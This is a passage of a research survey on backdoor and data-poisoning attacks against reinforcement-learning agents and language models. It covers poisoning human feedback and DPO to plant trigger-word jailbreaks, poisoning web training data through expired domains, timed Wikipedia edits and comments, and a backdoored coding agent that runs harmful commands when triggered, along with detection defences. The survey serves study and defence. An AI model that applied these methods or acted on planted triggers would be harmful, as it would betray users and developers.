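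Rathbun and colleagues proved that if the target action always gets credit for the best available outcome, it is optimal on every marked observation in any environment. They also proved that the best policy on unmarked observations does not change. The proof again assumes that marked and unmarked observations never coincide, and that the attacker knows which action is best. The practical version, Q-Incept, only estimates which action is best, by training its own Q-network on the agent's records. It relabels steps on which the agent did unusually well. On steps where another action turned out badly, it keeps the action and sets the reward to the minimum.

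The table gives attack success rates when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the range seen so far. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Task | Time steps marked | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
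| Merging on a highway | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

SleeperNets had succeeded every time on the highway task when its rewards were unlimited. Breakout is easy to poison because a single move rarely matters, so success in that game is weak evidence of success on other tasks. Q-Incept succeeded less than 5% of the time on the network task when it did not rewrite actions. The highway task remained difficult to poison even when one step in ten was marked. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this is partly because all the task's rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot penalise other actions.

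An attacker who can only tamper with a stored data set can also rewrite its records. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) alters up to 5% of the records used in offline reinforcement learning. Offline algorithms tend to give little weight to anything unlike their data, so a conspicuous trigger or an absurd action may have no effect. The trigger in this attack is one sensor reading set to a high but ordinary value that does not fit the other readings. The attacker then replaces the recorded action with a nearby but worse one and gives it a high reward.

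### A printed trigger and a real robot

These agents all ran in simulators, where the attacker could write the trigger directly into the observation. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using a camera and a laser scanner. Their trigger is a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the laser readings. Those readings differ each time the robot approaches the patch, and the patch's appearance varies with distance, angle and lighting.

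During training in a simulator, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) produces many variants of the patch. The program resizes, tilts, recolours and partly covers them before pasting them into the camera image. It does this at the 5% of time steps where the agent's action turned out much better or much worse than expected, since these affect learning most. To test the attack, the researchers printed a patch from the same generator and put it in the robot's path. The attack succeeded if the robot then did what they had chosen, such as turning right or driving at an obstacle.

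| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Obeyed the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| New attack, one fixed patch in training | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| New attack, patches not resized or recoloured | 88.5% | 56.7% |

These figures are for a robot trained with PPO. With the related algorithm TRPO, the new attack succeeded 76.3% of the time. Marking 15% of time steps instead of 5% raised the success rate with PPO to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of runs without the patch.

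Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert patches into a small part of the training data. But after each ordinary update, their algorithm makes a second one that trains the policy directly to give the attacker's command when the patch is visible. Someone who only supplied images could not do that, so the experiment shows what a dishonest trainer could achieve. The second update also makes the comparison with older attacks uneven, because those have to work through the rewards. The physical result is still important because it shows that a backdoor learned in a simulator can work on a real robot using only a piece of paper.

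The attacks differ mostly in the access they need during training.

| Attack | Control at training time | Control at test time |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | The whole training process | A mark on the object or image |
| Poisoned demonstrations | Stored observations | A mark on the camera image, at well-chosen moments |
| TrojDRL, weak | Observations and rewards during play | A mark on the screen |
| TrojDRL, strong or untargeted | The same, and the agent's actions | A mark on the screen |
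| SleeperNets | Records of observations and rewards | A mark on the observation |
| Q-Incept | The same, and recorded actions | A mark on the observation |
| CS-GBA | Records in a fixed data set | One sensor reading |
| Robot attack | Camera images and policy updates | A printed patch on the floor |

### Catching a backdoor while the agent runs

Defences designed for classifiers often look for a group of unusual training examples. Kiourti and colleagues tried one that groups inputs by the activity they cause in the network's last layer, and it missed their backdoor. The marked screens were too few to form a group of their own, and the agent had several legitimate reasons for taking the target action. A check for rewards outside the normal range would expose SleeperNets but not Q-Incept. Someone who receives a finished agent may have no training data to inspect, only the agent's behaviour.

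BehaviorGuard compares the agent's action probabilities with those from runs known to be clean. If $p_k$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in the clean runs, the drift score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

The defence activates after five consecutive scores above the level that only 5% of clean scores exceed. Until the drift stops, it then replaces about half of the agent's actions with the most common action at the same point in the clean runs. With the trigger showing, this raised the average Seaquest score from 141 to 1,656, about the same as in an unattacked game. It worked equally well against an attack with bounded rewards. SHINE, an older defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent, recovered only 72% of the performance lost to that attack.

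The replacement action depends on how many steps have passed, not on what the agent currently sees. This may work better in an Atari game, which unfolds in much the same way each time, than on a road. The five-step wait is short compared with the 24 steps that a poisoned Breakout agent survived, but an attacker who needs only one or two well-timed errors might succeed before the defence reacts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the clean measurements may need repeating whenever the environment or the opponents change, and did not test attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

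*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) judges each step separately and needs the agent's observations and actions, but not its probabilities. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. It then flags a step as suspicious if the model's uncertainty is high, which happens when the step is unlike anything in those episodes. The model requires whole episodes as input, so PolicyGuard completes the current episode with the endings of recorded ones. Collecting 20,000 episodes is easy in a video game but would take a long time with a physical robot.

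Across seven games, a triggered step had higher uncertainty than a normal one about 86% of the time. In four of these games, the trigger was a sequence of moves by an opponent, so the attacker needed no access to the victim's screen at test time. The method did equally well when the attacker wrote the backdoor into the agent's program as an explicit rule, while several older defences did no better than guessing in that case.

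Guo and Huang detected 80% of triggered steps against Q-Incept in Breakout and raised a false alarm on 10% of normal ones. If one step in 100 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine, so an operator could not stop the agent at every alarm. Detection also became much worse when they added strong random noise to the observations.

In two of the two-player games, they tested an attacker who knew about the defence and chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the uncertainty low. The agent learned the backdoor only when the poison rate exceeded 40%, and by then it played noticeably worse without the trigger and its triggered actions were easy to detect.

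## Poisoning the human feedback that trains a language model

Developers often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on how people judge its answers. An attacker who cannot change those rewards directly may still be one of the people judging the answers.

### How choices between answers become rewards

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on example conversations. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developers use thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

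$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers $y^+$. If nine in ten annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the loss is lowest when the refusal scores higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

The language model then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them. This makes the language model a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The training algorithm, usually PPO, looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

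$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was after fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer to 20% of harmful requests and refuses the rest, and $\beta$ is 1. The refusal's advantage of 2.2 cuts the share of harmful answers to about 3%. Now suppose an attacker makes nine in ten comparisons favour the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a certain word. This reverses the advantage for those prompts, and the best policy gives a harmful answer to 69% of them. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the share rises to 95%.

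Poisoning human feedback is a form of reward poisoning, but it gives the attacker less control than writing a false reward for each state and action. The attacker who poisons feedback supplies comparisons, and the reward model generalises from those and the honest ones together.

### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator who wants the trained model to comply with any harmful request that contains a secret trigger word, even on topics absent from the poisoned data, and to behave safely otherwise. The annotator writes harmful prompts that include the word and marks the more harmful response as the better one. They need no access to the model's weights, but they cannot write the responses themselves, and they no longer choose between responses once the reward model takes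 over the scoring.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this with a public data set of about 42,500 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two responses. They added the word to randomly selected prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer of two responses higher, and whether the word made the final language model give harmful answers.

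| Poisoned comparisons | Reward model's accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word | Backdoor in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5%, the reward model preferred the harmful response more often than not when the word was present. With 5% poisoned, it almost completely reversed its usual judgements on prompts containing the word; an exact reversal would score about 27%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, which makes the attack hard to notice. But for both model sizes, the final language model acquired the backdoor only when at least 5% of the comparisons, over 2,100, were poisoned.

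### Why the second stage resists

The reward model's accuracy hardly changes between 4% and 5% poisoning, so that alone cannot explain why the backdoor appears. The language model also has to learn that harmful answers earn a higher reward. PPO trains the model on its own responses, so a model that always refuses never receives the reward for complying. If it complied with one triggered request in 1,000, for example, 2,100 poisoned prompts would produce only about two harmful answers to reinforce. The KL penalty makes this harder by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

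Rando and Tramèr argue that more poison helps the attack by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered prompts into the second stage. In line with this, a 3% poison rate was enough when they ran PPO over the prompts twice, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. A 3% rate was also enough when all the poison concerned one topic, murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. They also suggest, without testing it, that RLHF resists poisoning partly because annotators often disagree, so it already has to tolerate some wrong labels.

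The attack depends on the developers using the same prompts in both stages and not checking the labels. If the second stage used new prompts, the language model would never encounter the secret word while being trained with rewards.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides evidence for the explanation based on discovery. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data, the reward model's data or both, in experiments on Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (about 90 examples) produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but ordinary PPO training then suppressed it almost completely. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself. Together, the two attacks succeeded on all but the smallest model. The fine-tuning poison apparently taught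 the model to produce harmful answers occasionally, and the poisoned reward model then reinforced them.

The failure of the reward-model attack at 5% seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who also poisoned the fine-tuning data but write that their attack works even when those data are clean. Sanderson and colleagues had trained their models on 4,500 examples of refusals, which may have made harmful answers rarer from the start.

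### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. The formula for the best policy can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

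$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Training becomes supervised learning on the stored comparisons. The data already contain a harmful answer labeled "preferred", so the attacker no longer has to wait for the model to write one.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested how much this helps, using the same Anthropic data. Attacking DPO took about as much poisoned data as attacking PPO (4–5%) when they chose the comparisons at random, but much less when they chose them carefully.

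The DPO gradient gives each comparison a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$, where $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the model's current probabilities. The weight is large when the model's ranking contradicts the label. Suppose the model scores the safe response 3 points above the harmful one. If the attacker swaps the labels, the comparison gets a weight of 0.95. With a gap of 0.2, it would get only 0.55. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore trained a model on clean data and poisoned the comparisons it ranked most confidently. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's responses to triggered prompts were after five passes through the data.

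| Poisoned comparisons | Chosen at random | Chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% of the data did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. The attack on Mistral 7B was fairly weak at 0.5% but strong at 1%. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, by contrast, poisoning the most harmful conversations instead of random ones made little difference to the reward model.

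Choosing the most useful comparisons to poison requires white-box access, including the whole data set and a clean version of the model. An attacker without the model could try a surrogate, but the most useful comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, the other two models in the study. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured this overlap but did not test an attack designed on one model against another.

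The attack was much harder without a trigger. Even when the attacker chose which comparisons to poison, they had to swap the labels on 25% of the data, which had about the same effect as swapping 50% at random.

Sanderson and colleagues found a lower threshold for random poison. With DPO on the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 1.5% of comparisons made the model comply with 93% of triggered harmful requests, and poisoning 2% raised this to 100%. When they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning (only about 23 examples), poisoning 1% of comparisons was enough to reach 100%. Fine-tuning poison alone had no effect after clean DPO, which suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

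By contrast, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that with 10% of comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Yet both models had learned the poisoned preference, giving the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the alternative for about 99% of prompts, up from less than 7% before DPO. The suggested explanation is that DPO rewards a model for ranking one response above another, not for making the preferred response likely, so both can remain improbable while the model writes something else.

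These thresholds measure different things. Pathmanathan and colleagues averaged harmfulness ratings, while the other two studies counted successful attacks. The studies also used different models and training settings.

### What a swapped label does

For a simplified DPO model, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* calculates the effect of a swapped label exactly. The logarithm of each response's probability is linear in a list of features, apart from a term shared by all responses to the prompt. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, swapping the label changes the gradient by

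$$\beta\, \Delta\psi$$

whatever the current weights are. The attacker has to find a set of existing comparisons whose fixed shifts add up to the change needed to make the target policy optimal. This problem is NP-hard in general, but there is a simple lower limit on the number of swaps. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, and no feature list is longer than 1, the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert / (2\beta)$ of them to reach the target exactly.

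In this formula, a small $\beta$ weakens each swap, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a small $\beta$ made their models easier to poison. The results differ because the simplified model has a separate penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point, whereas in the experiments $\beta$ itself limited how far the model could move.

An attacker can also leave the preferences correct and alter other parts of the training data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about images by making imperceptible changes to the training images, so that honest comparisons push the model towards the attacker's goal. The method aligns gradients, as the clean-label attacks on image classifiers do, and it achieved high success rates on four models with small amounts of poison.

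### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers increasingly train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Sanderson and colleagues consider this method essentially robust to preference poisoning, because it uses no preference labels to falsify.

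An attacker can still poison the prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, a poison rate of roughly 2%. The checking program was unchanged and worked correctly. The poisoned prompts linked a problem to a harmful request so that the model tended to lose the reward if it refused. Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not know the victim's architecture, so they selected the prompts with surrogate models.

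During training on the poisoned mathematics data, the rewards for the mathematics were correct, but they also reinforced the harmful text that came with it. After training, five models from three families gave harmful responses to 64–76% of triggered requests, compared with 9–25% before. They solved about as many problems as models trained on clean data and were about as safe when the trigger was absent.

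When several computers share the work of writing responses, an attacker who runs one of them can write some of the responses. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed that such an attacker could achieve success rates of up to 100% in 50 rounds of GRPO. Checking how probable each response was, or having a language model judge it, stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long.

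### Votes from ordinary users

Companies also collect feedback from the people who use their chatbots. A user can choose a prompt and vote on the response, but cannot write it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this limited access can be enough to poison a model. The simulated attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. The random choice matters because users cannot upvote a response that the model never gives, and upvoting one that it always gives teaches it little.

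They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 votes, of which 10% were poisoned. The training method, KTO, learns from single upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons. They tested the model by asking it about the same subject without the instruction to choose at random.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
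| A made-up animal | 5% | 65% | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure program code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

The figures are the shares of answers that matched the attacker's choice. The multiple-choice results overstate how well the model had learned the false facts. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model reverted to its earlier answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were poisoned, only 16% of its open answers contained the falsehood. The insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it do so more often.

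With DPO, the attack on the made-up animal reached only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. This effect is much smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

For the false news, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. A hundred poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate in multiple choice. Ordinary votes on unrelated subjects do little to contradict one false claim, so adding more of them need not dilute its effect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the data set. This seems to conflict with the false-news finding, but it concerns steering the model to a chosen policy as a whole.

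Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial chatbot, whose operator may filter votes. Users can also give harmful feedback without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a conversation from real chat logs in which a user praised a model for responses that broke its safety rules.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is uncertain whether they changed what it had learned. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. After Tay posted offensive tweets, Microsoft said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", according to Ingram (2016) in Fortune. Microsoft later blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability,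 but did not explain how the attack worked.

Tay had a command that made it repeat whatever a user wrote. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the events from tweets and posts on the message board 4chan. 4chan users tried for almost six hours to provoke Tay, with little success, until someone discovered the command. Another user posted instructions five minutes later. A news report carried by Zeus News, based on a search of more than 96,000 tweets, also found that many of the worst were copies of users' words.

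Many accounts say that Tay absorbed these words and began to use them unprompted. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) describes this as learning, and the AI Incident Database gives an example. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". No one had told Tay to repeat that, but the sentence could equally have come from text it learned from before its release, and nothing in the sentence links it to the users who attacked Tay that day.

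Exploring Possibility Space, written without access to Tay's code, at first said that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary, then withdrew the claim after finding no evidence for it. If Tay only repeated what users dictated, the users misused a feature without changing the system's policy. Biggio and Roli call the incident poisoning, which is correct only if Tay also learned from those messages. The public evidence does not establish that it did.

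## How poisoned data reaches a language model's training set

Like the messages sent to Tay, a poisoned document can change a language model only if the model trains on it. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers assumed this would happen and put the poison into the data themselves.

The text that a language model learns from first goes through several steps before training. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves the code of each web page it visits. Many developers use the public archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, instead of crawling the web themselves. An extraction program then turns the code into plain text and removes menus and other clutter. Filters remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and pages that look badly written, and the developer trains on what is left. An attacker who puts text on a web page usually controls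 none of these steps.

### Buying expired addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to demonstrate in practice that an outsider could poison widely used data sets. Their first attack exploits the way publishers distribute large image collections. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, many publishers release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, so users have to download the images from the original sites. If the owner of a site stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy the name and serve different images at the old addresses.

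The researchers found expired domains in all ten of the data sets they checked. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images, or 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. Older data sets contain more expired domains, but even new ones have some. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect them.

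Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of these data sets and logged the requests to see whether people still downloaded the data. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

Because the attacker cannot edit the captions, they have to buy domains whose images already have useful ones. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked ten words, such as "apple". For each word, they took 1,000 images whose captions contained it and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. A model trained on the altered data gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures. In a parallel test, a safety filter built on the same model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the data set.

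A publisher can prevent this attack by adding a cryptographic hash to each entry in the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six data sets added hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download program. Three large data sets that appeared after the warning had no hashes. However, harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one data set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insists on a match loses most of the data.

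### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers mostly train language models on stored copies of text, which an attacker cannot alter later by buying a domain, so the attacker has to change the page before somebody copies it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month and does not allow crawlers on its live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in the snapshot.

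Carlini and colleagues noticed that the snapshot program went through the articles in a predictable order and at a steady pace. They could estimate to within an hour, on average, when it would reach a given article. About 32% of the edits that volunteers reverted had stayed up for longer than an hour. A well-timed edit would therefore often enter the snapshot and remain there after a volunteer had corrected the live article.

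They estimated from records of past edits, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The estimate uses conservative assumptions about timing but leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on abusive users, which would probably stop an attack on this scale. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because copying a smaller edition is faster and more predictable.

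Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply trusted volunteers' corrections before releasing it. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught before release from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

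Wikipedia's share of training data has since shrunk. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would affect about 0.004% of that corpus. This could still be several hundred thousand articles, but they would all be on one closely watched site.

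### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could poison training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites, which spammers and propagandists already use. The attacker needs no access to the developer's data, code or model, and does not know which pages the crawler will visit.

Researchers estimated the chance that a poisoned comment reaches the training set by multiplying the chances of passing each step. They first searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They then replaced real comments in stored pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3.

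| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the inserted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. A further check for duplicate documents made no difference.

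Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, so Graf and colleagues took that number as the attacker's goal. With a 0.13% chance of success per page, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues' own estimate is 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The 190,000 pages include those with no comment section. An attacker who skips those needs to post only about 6,300 comments, since roughly 4% of posted comments pass the remaining steps. But a page with comments may not accept them from strangers. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of pages with comments had a form that required no account. If the attacker can use only those pages, and comments on them pass the filters at the same rate, the number of pages to try rises to over 800,000.

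Graf and colleagues only simulated insertion, posting comments to test sites on their own computers to avoid harming real ones. On a real site, a spam filter might reject the comment, or a moderator might delete it before the crawler arrives. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and stricter rules.

They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% to show that comments could affect more documents. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering discards many ordinary pages as well as poisoned ones, so poisoned pages could make up more than 0.13% of what remains. But the attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section.

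The filters offer little protection because they score whole pages. A short comment under a long article barely changes the page's score, so it passes or fails with the article. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. For the same reason, the attacker's comments did not survive significantly more often when a language model repeatedly rewrote them using feedback from the filters.

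Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of the rewritten pages. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but their triggers survived in only 7%, and strings of random characters almost never survived. Rewriting may therefore stop a backdoor that depends on an odd trigger word but leave a biased opinion in fluent English intact.

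A developer could strip out comments during extraction or filter them separately from the article. They could also compare two crawls of the same page and treat new comments with suspicion. Website owners can reduce the risk by requiring an account to comment or limiting how fast anyone can post.

### Why adverts fail

Online advertising also lets outsiders put text on other people's pages, and an advertiser can reach thousands of sites through one exchange. But for most adverts, the page's code contains only an empty space and a script that fetches the advert when a visitor's browser runs it. Common Crawl saves the code without running the scripts, so it misses these adverts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising spaces in its archive.

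They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. About 76% of the spaces now held an advert, but in a frame that the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page, so its words did not appear in the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, which consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray program code rather than anything written by an advertiser. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which the site's owner chooses and publishes as part of the page.

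### What the comments do to a model

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text to which they had added poison directly. The poison favored one company or its products over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. They then tested each model on pairs of new statements that differed only in which company they favored, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. Models trained on clean text did so 52–55% of the time.

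The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure. Poison rates are shares of tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. The last column shows the increase that remained after instruction tuning, in which the model trains on clean example conversations.

| Weights in the model | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning |
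|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Each pair of companies had only 20 test pairs, so the one to three points left in the largest models may be little more than noise.

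The poison in the table imitated a chat transcript, with labels for the user and the assistant, so a developer could easily filter it out. Poison without the labels worked almost as well before instruction tuning but had no effect on the largest model afterwards.

At the lowest poison rate, larger models seem easier to poison, but they were also trained on more text, and therefore on more poison. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.001% amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 comments could change a model's preferences, and it did not test backdoors.

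### Data sets and models from third parties

An attacker can avoid the crawler and its filters by publishing a data set or a finished model for others to use. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned data sets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause malicious code to run on a user's machine. An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint has controlled all of the training, like the dishonest company in *BadNets*, whereas one who publishes a poisoned data set controls only the examples.

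*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, suggests that this difference matters. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, to act as coding agents that run a harmful command when a trigger appears in a file or other tool output. They defined the poison rate as the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Outside the tasks used in training, the backdoor never worked at rates of 10% or less, but it worked 33–63% of the time at 25% and 84–95% of the time at 50%. They also added an untriggered twin of each poisoned example, so at the 50% setting a quarter of all the training examples were poisoned. Someone who publishes a checkpoint can reach that level, which would be impossible for someone who contributes only a few examples to a large data set.

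The publisher can also repair the backdoor's side effects. Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on a test of command-line work from 31% to 24%. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised it to 36%, above the original model's score, while the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. A user who compared scores on that test would have preferred the poisoned version. The larger model's score on a test of software repairs fell from 54% to 47% and stayed there, mainly because the model ran out of time more often.

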